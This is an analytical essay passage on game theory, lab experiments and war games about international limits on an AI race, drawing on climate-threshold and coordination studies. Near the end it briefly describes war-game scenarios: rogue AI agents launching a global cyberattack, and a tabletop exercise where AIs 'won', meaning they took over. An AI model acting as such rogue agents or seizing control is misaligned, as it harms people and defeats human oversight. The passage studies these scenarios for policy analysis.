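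Leaders can also combine rewards with threats. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Companies that met its standards could charge governments more, while those that didn't would risk losing valuable markets. The standards would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe chose this aim, which is more modest than capping capabilities, because they think traditional arms control suits AI poorly. A cartel could use the same incentives to enforce a cap, but that would mean asking companies to give up their most valuable product.

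### Would the leaders want to?

The AI race differs from Kindleberger's world economy because dominance is also what the competitors are trying to win. His hegemon was already dominant and protected its position by keeping order, whereas an AI leader that holds back may give up a decisive advantage over its rivals. Chatham House describes such an advantage as the key goal of US-China competition. But the leader also has a reason to accept a limit. Under one agreed today, the United States would keep most of the world's AI chips and the best models, and it could lose both in a race that ended badly.

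That answer will not reassure China, which would be accepting second place. Other countries might also suspect the limit was meant to keep them dependent. One remedy is to cap capability at a level everyone may reach. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium works like this, with the leader holding back while the follower races to catch up.

Their model also allows a comparison with a limit that freezes the gap. In one of their examples, the leader is at the safety threshold and the follower is 0.1 behind, the distance a firm covers at full speed in 0.1 units of time. The effective hazard is 0.9, a level at which racing and pacing are both equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh give the leader's payoffs for racing immediately and for waiting and then racing, and the other payoffs follow from their formulas. Each payoff is relative to that firm's own current profit.

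| What the firms do | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Both pace from the start, so the gap stays | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| The follower catches up, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| The follower catches up, then both race | 0.340 | 0.428 |

Both firms would rather freeze the gap between them than race, so a follower that rejects every limit favouring the leader hurts itself. The follower would still prefer to catch up before a limit takes effect, which the leader opposes. They disagree about how to share the benefits of a limit, and giving the follower access to the leader's technology might settle the dispute.

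Even a leader that fears losing its lead can have reason to wait. In this example, letting the follower catch up leaves the leader about 0.005 worse off if the follower then races, and about 0.025 better off if the follower then paces. Waiting is therefore better for the leader if it sees more than about a 17% chance that the follower will pace.

The objection is stronger when the lead is long. Once the lead exceeds about 0.29, this leader would rather race than let the follower catch up, even if it were certain that both would pace afterwards. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader becomes more willing to pause as its lead grows. The laggard then races to exploit the pause, but the leader would probably still win. Fudenberg and Koh's leader permanently loses profit when its rival catches up. A country with a long lead might therefore accept a limit only if it could keep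 part of that lead.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that a leader keeps racing when its capability is too far above the safety threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and the danger would continue in the meantime. An offer to let a rival catch up is therefore more likely early on, while developers can still control what they have built.

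## Uncertainty about where the danger begins: a model and its experiments

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model always know where the safety threshold is, so they can stop at it, but nobody knows where it lies for real AI systems. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) shows that when countries know the threshold, an agreement can often avoid a catastrophe without their having to punish anyone. When they are unsure of it, they usually fail, even if they all agree that it exists and that crossing it would be terrible.

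### A threshold everyone can see

In Barrett's model, countries contribute by reducing their emissions, and three things determine a country's payoff. It gains from every unit any country contributes, because slower warming does less harm. It pays for its own contribution, and each extra unit costs more than the last. If total contributions fall short of a threshold, it also loses X, the damage from a catastrophe such as the collapse of the polar ice sheets. For AI, a contribution would be development that a country gives up.

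One of his examples has 20 countries and a threshold of 600. If the total is Q and a country contributes q, its payoff is

- Q − q²/2 when Q is at least 600
- Q − q²/2 − X when Q is less than 600.

If every country contributes its share of 30, each gets 150. A country that cheats contributes only 1, because any further unit costs it more than the 1 it gets back. The total then falls to 571 and the cheat gets 570.5 − X, so a country gains nothing by cheating if X is at least 420.5. In that case, as Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces" the agreement. Every country contributing 1 is still an equilibrium, though, since none would gain by raising the total to 600 alone. The countries are therefore in an assurance game, and a treaty only has to get them to the better equilibrium.

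Smaller catastrophes are harder to prevent. When X is between 50 and 420.5, the countries would all be better off if they all stayed on the safe side, but each gains by cheating, as in a prisoner's dilemma. This middle range exists only because contributions do some good besides preventing the catastrophe, and a country that cheats still benefits from the others' contributions. An AI limit could have the same problem if it also reduced ordinary accidents and misuse.

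People can fail to coordinate even when they know the threshold, as the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues showed in a 2008 experiment that Barrett takes as his starting point. Six players received €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, each had a 90% chance of losing everything. Each player would have kept €20 if everyone had contributed €2 every round, compared with an average of €4 if nobody had contributed. Only half of the ten groups reached the target.

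Barrett thinks they failed mainly because the rules barred them from communicating, which negotiators can always do. Another experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, supports this explanation. Communication improved the results even in culturally mixed groups, though it had no effect on genuine free riders.

A treaty could also deter countries from leaving. If one of the six players left, the other five could contribute €84 between them and stop. The sixth would then do no worse by paying the missing €36 than by risking the loss, and would end up with €4 instead of the €20 it would have kept by staying. This works only if the five can commit to stopping at €84.

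### Why a hidden threshold makes cheating pay

If the threshold in the 20-country example is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 550 and 650, the countries must contribute 650 in total, or 32.5 each, to be certain of safety. A country that holds back a little saves 31.5 per unit, after allowing for its own share of the benefit. Each missing unit raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, an expected loss to the country of X/100, so it will hold back unless X is at least 3,150. With a known threshold, the same small shortfall would have caused the catastrophe, and the country would have lost all of X.

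| Where the threshold may be | Smallest X that makes certain safety worthwhile for the group | Smallest X at which no country gains by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 421 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 3,150 |

(Barrett gives 8,703 and 9,923 for the last two figures. His formula in effect counts a country's saving twenty times. The lower figures here follow from his payoffs when one country cheats and the rest don't.) Uncertainty has little effect on what the group should do, but it greatly changes each country's incentives.

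Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If X could be anything from 0 to 1,200, a country that leaves the group short of a known threshold still loses 600 on average, which is more than enough to deter it. Barrett's example is the millennium bug. Everyone knew that computers might fail when the year 2000 began, but nobody knew how bad the damage would be. He assumes that countries care only about average losses and agree on the average. Governments that disagree about it may still think they are playing different games, as in RAND's model.

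### Testing the theory with poker chips

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested these predictions on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and up to ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Each group had only 100 cheap chips, so it could not avoid this loss without contributing expensive ones.

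Before contributing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. In some groups the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and in others the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips. A spinning wheel determined the actual value afterwards. The instructions never mentioned the climate, so the results apply equally to other dangers of the same form.

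| What the students didn't know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Students who didn't know the threshold proposed and pledged more than those who did, but contributed about half as much. In each of the two groups that knew the threshold but failed to reach it, one student contributed far less than promised.

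The theory was too pessimistic in predicting that students facing a hidden threshold would contribute nothing. When only the threshold was unknown, 30% contributed nothing, but 36% contributed exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. Governments might likewise agree to inexpensive measures, such as testing models and reporting incidents, but not to giving up capabilities.

The theory also predicts how narrow the uncertainty must be for cooperation to resume. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of w chips, each chip reduces the buyer's expected loss by €15/w, so the buyer gains only when w is below 15.8. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared five ranges, with ten groups of ten students in each.

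| Threshold | Expected loss from withholding one chip | Groups certain to be safe | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

(The second column assumes the group has contributed just enough to be safe.) When groups knew the threshold to within five chips either way (a range of 145 to 155), some were certain to be safe, and the other six still had at least a 30% chance of being safe. When they knew it only to within ten chips (140 to 160), every group suffered the loss.

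These students decided only once, but in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 40 groups of six played for ten rounds, with $40 for each player. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of those groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

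| Information about the threshold | Average total contributed | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | $124 | 70% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half, while the wide one had no reliable effect. Even after the narrow warning, only 20% of groups contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed safety. But uncertainty did less damage here than in the poker chip games. Groups that received no warning contributed about nine times the $11 that the theory predicted, perhaps because they could see each other's contributions during the game.

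### Pledges and grades

If promises mean little when the threshold is hidden, public criticism might give them more weight. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested this idea, on which the Paris climate agreement relies, in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*. The 195 students played in groups of five, and each had 20 chips, 15 of them expensive. A group that contributed 50 chips or fewer was certain to lose €20 per member, and the risk of this loss fell steadily to zero as contributions rose to 100 chips. An expensive chip reduced each member's expected loss by only €0.40, so the students faced a prisoner's dilemma.

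The groups set a target, made individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. In some groups, members also graded each other on the German school scale of 1 to 6, after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end.

With or without grades, pledges fell short of targets and contributions fell short of pledges. Grading raised targets and pledges more reliably than contributions. Grading at the end worked best. Contributions were 19% higher than without grades, and the average risk of catastrophe was 62% instead of 84%, but the increase in contributions was only borderline statistically significant. Grading at the other two times made no significant difference.

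A few free riders caused much of the shortfall. The six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer had an average of 1.7 members who gave little in the first stage, compared with 0.1 in the eleven most successful groups. Other members saw this and reduced their own contributions in the second stage. A review of AI limits would be harder because a government can hide a training run, whereas the students could count every chip.

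### From students to states

Laboratory experiments can show whether a change in the rules changes what people do, because the experimenters hold everything else fixed. These experiments are good evidence that hiding a threshold weakens cooperation and that non-binding promises don't restore it. Barrett and Dannenberg claim no more than this, and write that a laboratory experiment can't tell us what will happen after Paris.

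The figure of 15.8 chips, for example, depends on the prices in the game and doesn't show how precisely governments must know the threshold for AI. The success rates are also rough, because there were only ten groups for each range.

States differ from these students in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder. They negotiate for years, and can pay or punish each other. They are also unequal, and a government risks far more than €15 if it trusts the wrong rival. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, point out that the people making such decisions are often representatives whom voters can remove. A leader might therefore refuse a sacrifice that most citizens would make themselves, or bargain harder on their behalf. The students also knew the exact range of possible thresholds and that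 every value in it was equally likely, while nobody has such a range for AI.

### The unknown threshold in AI

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) observes that it may be unclear which AI capabilities are dangerous until after someone has developed them. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), which counts disruptive technologies such as AI among these dilemmas, notes that misinformation can add to the uncertainty about a threshold. A company that wants to keep developing AI has a reason to claim that the danger is far off.

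In Barrett's model, countries cross the threshold through their total emissions, whereas the danger from AI may depend on the single most capable system. A hidden threshold can have much the same effect in that case. Suppose two equally advanced states can each take one more step in capability. If only one takes it, that state gains 3 and its rival loses 2. If both take it, each gains 1. Each state would lose 200 in a catastrophe, and the risk is the same whether one or both take the step. If the fatal step is equally likely to be any of the next 100, the next one carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, or an expected loss of 2 for each state.

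| Where the fatal step may be | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the next 100 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| Any of the next 50 | −1 | 0 | −3 | −6 | Assurance game | 75% |
| The next one | −197 | 0 | −199 | −202 | Assurance game | 1.5% |

Knowing where the danger begins can thus almost replace trust. With 100 possible steps, each safe step also leaves fewer places where the danger could begin. If the states treat each step as a separate decision, the game becomes an assurance game after 34 steps, but by then they have run a 34% risk of catastrophe. They might also conclude from their good luck that the danger is further off than they had thought, and continue.

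This may help explain why people who fear a catastrophe still take part in the race. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, who has put the risk of a civilization-wide catastrophe at 10% to 25%. They also cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would happen without him.

Better tests of AI models could narrow the range. Barrett warns that early signs of a climate threshold can be false or missing, and that they tend to come when stopping is already expensive. The same could be true of tests that detect a dangerous capability only once a model has it. Under his model's assumptions, however, a treaty among up to three countries can achieve full cooperation even without the threat of catastrophe, which would matter if the United States and China could settle the problem between themselves.

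### Can a red line replace the missing threshold?

Governments that can't find the real threshold could agree on an artificial one. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and companies have since published frameworks naming capabilities that would trigger safeguards or a pause in deployment. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign, calls for clear and verifiable limits on universally unacceptable risks. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), its workshops converged on six areas, including loss of control, offensive hacking, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The study also finds that negotiators would have little national practice to build on where the potential harm is most severe.

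An agreed line would help in an assurance game because everyone would know what counted as a breach. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which an intermediate target modestly improved a group's chance of reaching the final target, but the players also knew the final threshold.

When the real threshold is hidden, agreeing on a line doesn't change the consequences of crossing that line. The students in the poker chip games could have agreed to contribute 200 chips, which would have made them safe, and 29% of those who were unsure only about the threshold proposed this. But if everyone had contributed 20 chips, a student who held one back would have saved €0.95 and lost €0.15 on average. A developer that slightly exceeds an agreed capability limit is in a similar position. Usually nothing terrible happens, and its rivals may then take the limit less seriously.

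A red line can work like a real threshold only if crossing it is almost certain to bring a loss. Barrett suggests, tongue in cheek, a "Doomsday Machine" that would set off a catastrophe once greenhouse gases reached a specified level. Schelling told him of a similar idea from the early nuclear age, when some people speculated that after a certain number of nuclear explosions, one more might destroy all life on the Earth's surface. The proposal was that, if anyone could establish the number, almost that many should be set off so that nobody would dare to use another weapon.

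The US Congress tried a milder version with the "fiscal cliff", a set of tax rises and spending cuts due to take effect at the end of 2012 unless Congress passed new legislation. Barrett notes that some people called it a "fiscal slope" because the economy wouldn't have entered recession at once.

For AI, the artificial loss would be a penalty, such as losing access to chips. It needn't be as bad as a catastrophe, because fear of the real danger also deters racing. In the example with 100 possible steps, an expected penalty of more than 1 is enough to remove the temptation to race alone.

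The line must also be clear. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that existing definitions of AI thresholds are largely qualitative or based on capabilities. If inspectors might reasonably place a line anywhere across 100 steps of capability, each step adds only one percentage point to the chance of a penalty, and the free-rider problem returns. A cap on training computation, such as the 10<sup>24</sup> operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, is much easier to define. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, so a cap low enough to be safe will probably also forbid many harmless systems.

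## Experiments on weakest-link groups and punishment

The students with the poker chips could make up for one another's low contributions because only the group's total counted. Participants can't do this under the weakest-link rule, but they also have less reason to free ride. Experimenters have tested whether groups cooperate under this rule.

### Large groups and pairs

The best-known test comes from Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Students played in groups of 14 to 16, and each chose an effort from 1 to 7. A student's payoff in dollars was

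0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. The students couldn't communicate, and after each round most groups learned only the lowest effort anyone had chosen.

Crawford (1991) reports in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* that the students' efforts varied widely at first, but 72% of them reached an effort of 1 within ten rounds. They had no incentive to cheat, since a student who dropped from 7 to 1 while the others stayed at 7 would have lost $0.60. Crawford attributes the collapse to strategic uncertainty, or uncertainty about what the others will do.

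The students' choices after the payoffs changed support this explanation. When effort cost nothing, choosing 7 was safe, and 84% of the students chose it immediately and 96% by the fifth round. When the cost returned, 84% dropped to choosing 1 within five rounds, despite their recent success.

Some of the players then played in pairs with the same payoffs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds. To see why pairs have an easier task, suppose the only choices are 7 and 1. Then R is 1.30, T and P are both 0.70 and S is 0.10, so choosing 7 has the higher expected payoff if the chance that everyone else will choose it is above 50%. In a pair, a player therefore needs to be more than 50% confident that one partner will choose 7. If players choose independently, the threshold for each of the others rises to 84% in a group of five and 95% in a group of 15.

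A small group wasn't enough on its own, though. When students changed partners every round, their efforts showed no clear trend. Fixed partners can build track records and respond to each other's choices, as the United States and China could.

### What gives groups confidence

Other laboratories have reproduced the collapse in groups of 6 to 14. Even so, *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of these experiments, concludes that coordination failure is probably the exception, because there are many ways to prevent it.

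Communication can help players cooperate. In two-player assurance games, coordination failure disappeared when both players could send messages, but remained common when only one could. Keeping the same partner also helps. In another experiment, 60% of the students who would keep their partner cooperated in the first round, compared with 30% of those who would not. Experience can help too. When students played 75 assurance games with varying payoffs, 65% cooperated in the first ten rounds even when the safe choice was relatively attractive, and about 90% did so in the last ten.

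Groups can also start small. Devetag and Ortmann describe experiments in which groups kept cooperating as they added members, provided they grew slowly and newcomers knew the group's history. An AI limit could likewise begin with two countries and admit others once it had a track record.

Showing players everyone's choices seems to help small groups, but it made little difference in Van Huyck and colleagues' large ones. Charging people to play overcame coordination failure completely in two experiments, one that auctioned places and one that set a fixed price. A likely reason is that nobody would pay to play if they expected a bad result, so each player could infer that the others were optimistic. A state might show similar confidence by giving up something valuable, such as its unmonitored chips, when it joins a treaty.

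### The weakest link and the sum compared

Carlsson, Ek and Lange compared the two rules directly in *All It Takes Is One* (2021). They had 580 students in Vienna play the poker chip game with tokens, again in groups of ten. The expensive tokens cost €0.50 each instead of €1, but the other payoffs were the same, including the €15 that each member lost if the group missed its threshold. The sum rule required 150 tokens in total from the group, while the weakest-link rule required at least 15 from every member. Some groups knew only a range for the threshold.

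The students first played without communicating, then exchanged non-binding pledges in new groups and played again. The average chances of avoiding the loss in the second round were:

| Threshold per member | Weakest link | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90% | 60% |
| 14 to 16 | 46% | 74% |
| 10 to 20 | 15% | 50% |

With only ten groups under each rule, the difference between 90% and 60% could be chance. The collapse of the weakest-link groups when the threshold was hidden is much clearer, and free riding doesn't explain it. With a range of 10 to 20, a member who held back one expensive token saved €0.45 (its price less the €0.05 return). If everyone else was contributing the same amount, this raised the risk by one-eleventh, an expected loss of €1.36. Under the sum rule, the expected loss was only about €0.15, so members gained by holding back a token, yet those groups did better.

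A few members were enough to make weakest-link groups fail. With the wide threshold range, 5% of the students contributed nothing, and 40% of the groups had at least one member who contributed less than the lowest possible threshold.

Pledges helped under both rules. When the threshold was known, they raised the chance of safety from 30% to 90% under the weakest-link rule and from 30% to 60% under the sum rule. With the wide range, they raised it only from 2% to 15% under the weakest-link rule and from 37% to 50% under the sum rule.

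The results for the sum rule conflict with those of the poker chip games, in which every group with such a wide range suffered the loss. The Vienna students mostly kept their pledges, and Carlsson, Ek and Lange suggest that practice rounds in the earlier games may have taught students not to trust each other's pledges. The price of a token may also matter, because withholding an expensive chip in the earlier games saved a student more than twice as much as withholding a token did in Vienna. A hidden threshold may therefore do less damage to an agreement when restraint requires less sacrifice.

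### Using trade to change the game

Confidence that others will contribute doesn't solve a free-rider problem. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, study whether trade restrictions can remove the temptation to free ride. Members of the agreement contribute to a public good and impose tariffs on countries that don't, and those countries retaliate with tariffs. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer similarly restricts trade with non-members.

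The students in their experiment played in groups of five. When the gains from trade were large, a player's payoffs in tokens were:

| Number of others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlinked: contribute | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Unlinked: hold back | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Linked: contribute | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Linked: hold back | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

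Without the link, a player always gets 3 more by not contributing. With it, contributing is better if at least three of the other four players contribute, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. A player should contribute if it thinks each of the others is more than 62.5% likely to do so. With smaller gains from trade, contributing is better only if all four others contribute, and the threshold rises to 87.5%.

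The groups played 25 rounds. After the first five, they voted every five rounds on whether to link. In some groups one vote was enough, as when a country imposes tariffs on its own. In others, linking required three or four votes, and everyone who voted for it had to contribute for the next five rounds.

| Gains from trade | Votes needed | Groups that linked at the first vote | Groups that linked at the last vote | Contributions in linked groups at the end |
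|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Large | 3, binding | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Small | 1 | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Small | 4, binding | 40% | 75% | 100% |

In the first five rounds, before any group could link, students contributed between 40% and 46% of the time. Groups that were still unlinked at the end contributed between 17% and 36% of the time.

When a single vote was enough, groups often linked trade to the public good before they had the support to make it work. After 15 of 18 such failures, they either kept failing or gave up the link. Groups that needed more votes took longer to link but then almost always succeeded. The commitment mattered more than the majority, since a majority vote that didn't bind its supporters worked no better than a single vote. The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and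 Dannenberg, 2022), also treats commitment as part of the multilateral approach. An AI treaty with trade penalties could do the same by taking effect only after enough of the capable states had joined.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, the penalty also has to be large enough that a country loses more from a trade war with all the others than it gains by free riding. The experiment used only payoffs that met this condition. A government that expects a decisive advantage from racing might accept the loss of trade, which would leave it in a prisoner's dilemma. The experiment also assumed free trade in unlinked groups, so it did not show how much existing cooperation a failed link might destroy.

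### Punishment by peers

The tariffs in that experiment were automatic, whereas states would have to decide whom to punish and how severely. In *Learning from regulatory failure* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2024), 288 students shared a simulated resource that was worth real money and could collapse if they took too much. At first, members of some groups could penalize one another but not communicate, while members of other groups could do both or neither.

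Groups that began with both or with neither soon reached voluntary agreements and cooperated moderately, but these agreements kept them from learning how penalties could improve their results. Groups that began with penalties alone often misunderstood what the penalties were for, and later abandoned them or used them crudely. When the researchers prompted these groups to discuss whether and why to punish, they learned to coordinate their penalties and avoid overusing them, and they cooperated more. Giving states the power to punish may therefore achieve little unless they also agree on what it is for.

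A penalty can solve an assurance problem too. In the minimum-effort game, a guaranteed fine of more than $0.10 for each step below 7 would have made 7 the best choice whatever the others did. But confidence that the others would choose 7 would have been enough without a fine, which is why information and small groups helped so much.

Penalties can also require a large budget when most players defect. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* (Góis, Santos and colleagues, 2019) models groups of ten in which cooperating costs each member 0.1 and a budget of 0.25 funds rewards or penalties. A lone cooperator who received the whole budget would more than recover the cost of cooperating. Spread over nine defectors, the same budget would reduce each one's payoff by less than 0.03, too little to make them cooperate. When only one defector is left, the full penalty of 0.25 is more than enough.

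Góis and colleagues find that the best policy is to reward cooperators until half the population cooperates, then punish defectors. When the perceived risk is low, switching too late does less harm than switching too early. For an AI limit, this would mean paying the states that join first and sanctioning the last holdouts. The result comes from a simulation in which players copy whoever is doing well, and governments may be more calculating.

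### When players care who is ahead

Most of these experiments paid players for their own results, not for outdoing others, but states also compete for power. As before, ψ is the rivalry coefficient, the weight a player puts on its rival's payoff. In the minimum-effort pairs, joint effort at 7 is worth 1.30 − 1.30ψ to each player, and dropping to 1 while the partner stays at 7 is worth 0.70 − 0.10ψ. When ψ is above 0.5, dropping is better, so the assurance game that pairs solved so easily becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

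*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a game between two rival companies in which the one further ahead at the end won a prize of 100. The 338 participants played in pairs for at least five rounds and nine on average. Each round, a company moved forward one step if it chose safe development and one and a half steps if it chose unsafe development. A winner that had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game, and the risk was proportionally smaller for a winner that had chosen it less often.

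Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers had registered both hypotheses in advance. In a later exploratory analysis, they found that participants tended to copy their rivals. When the two companies were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of that participant playing unsafe next were about 80% higher if the rival had just played unsafe.

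The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice, but this association was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among participants who had just played unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

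If governments copy each other in the same way, quickly confirming that a rival is holding back could keep one unsafe step from provoking another. But a setback in this game affects only the winner who took the risks, so the experiment doesn't test how people behave when one racer could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race and extended it to as many as five players. Adding players affected each model differently. A model could recall the rules well and still fail to track the race, and presenting the same game differently sometimes changed its choices. These simulations are therefore a poor substitute for experiments with people. No experiment described here combines a prize for leading with a catastrophe that everyone would share.

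## War games and simulated negotiations over AI

In a war game, people play governments, armies or companies in an invented crisis, and a facilitator decides what follows from their choices. War games about AI can combine a prize for leading with a catastrophe that everyone shares, a combination the paid experiments lacked. Players can also invent moves that no experimenter would have listed, such as bombing a data centre. But war games lack most of the control that made the experiments informative, and the players have no money at stake.

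### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on almost 200 hours of the game Intelligence Rising, played 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams usually play states, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Google or Baidu.

Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and decides how to allocate its AI research effort. A "technology tree" shows which advances depend on others. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator then resolves all the choices together. The game tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. With only two actions per turn, a government dealing with a crisis may have none left for a treaty.

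The companies generally ended up racing each other. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that companies emphasized safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, though these often came under strain, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

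The first two patterns matter for enforcement. A government can't reliably promise a rival that its country will hold back if its own companies are misleading it. And a state that is behind can attack the leader's project instead of racing or holding back, an option that Katzke and Futerman predicted but most of the formal models leave out.

These findings come from a structured interview with the game's three senior facilitators. Their recollections can identify recurring patterns, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often states would race or cooperate. The facilitators had also helped design the game, which aims to raise awareness of catastrophic risks and starts from conditions resembling a race, so it is not very surprising that races developed. The agreements are more informative, because players reached them despite a starting point that favoured competition.

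### Games about the United States and China

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as the American president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have built AGI and asks the government for support.

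The players disagreed about what to do, largely because they feared different things. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. In RAND's formal model, the first group thought the gain from winning was large compared with the harm from a catastrophe, and the second thought it was small. Advisers who read the same intelligence reports can therefore disagree about which game their country is playing.

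Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The players had to judge whether the company had really built AGI. Because the company had an obvious reason to exaggerate, they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly itself. A false claim by an American company could start a race with China, so monitoring would also be useful for checking domestic claims, a use that treaties rarely mention.

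The exercise can't show whether China would have accepted an understanding, because nobody played China. The scenario fixed its decisions in advance.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on four runs of another scenario, in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. The players' responses depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself, and these responses were incompatible. A government that blamed China might retaliate against the country whose help it needed to shut down the AI. Enforcing a limit therefore requires governments to detect that something has gone wrong and to identify who or what is responsible.

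Two games in the AI Futures series of tabletop exercises, in which someone also plays the AI, came closer to a negotiation over a limit. One participant reported that they differed mainly in which government took the danger seriously. In the first, a capable and very worried American government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the capable and worried government but failed to get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

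The participant attributes this to bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States probably wins the race and accepts some risk that AI takes over, so China has reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. When China proposes a deal, it has little to offer an American government that is ahead and unworried. In the second game, China couldn't even persuade Brazil to support its proposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States.

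A more worried government can compensate a less worried one for holding back, as the earlier example with RAND's numbers showed, but only if it has something the other wants. These two games suggest that a limit depends heavily on how worried the leading state is, but they are only two plays, and the second began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Another participant agreed that China was in a difficult position but thought it could have been bolder, and wanted to play again to see whether China could win by pushing harder for an early deal.

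Missiles also destroyed data centres in one of the games. Taiwan then became even more important, because a month of its chip production made up a larger share of the world's remaining computing power. A government that tries to enforce a limit by destroying chips would therefore have to control the supply of new ones.

Other US-China games have been about using AI in war. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran one between August 2023 and November 2024 with players from government, the armed forces, industry and universities. They faced a crisis over Taiwan and had to decide how to use a new AI tool (the scenario is in Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game*). The game tests whether AI makes a crisis harder to control, not whether two states would agree to stop building it.

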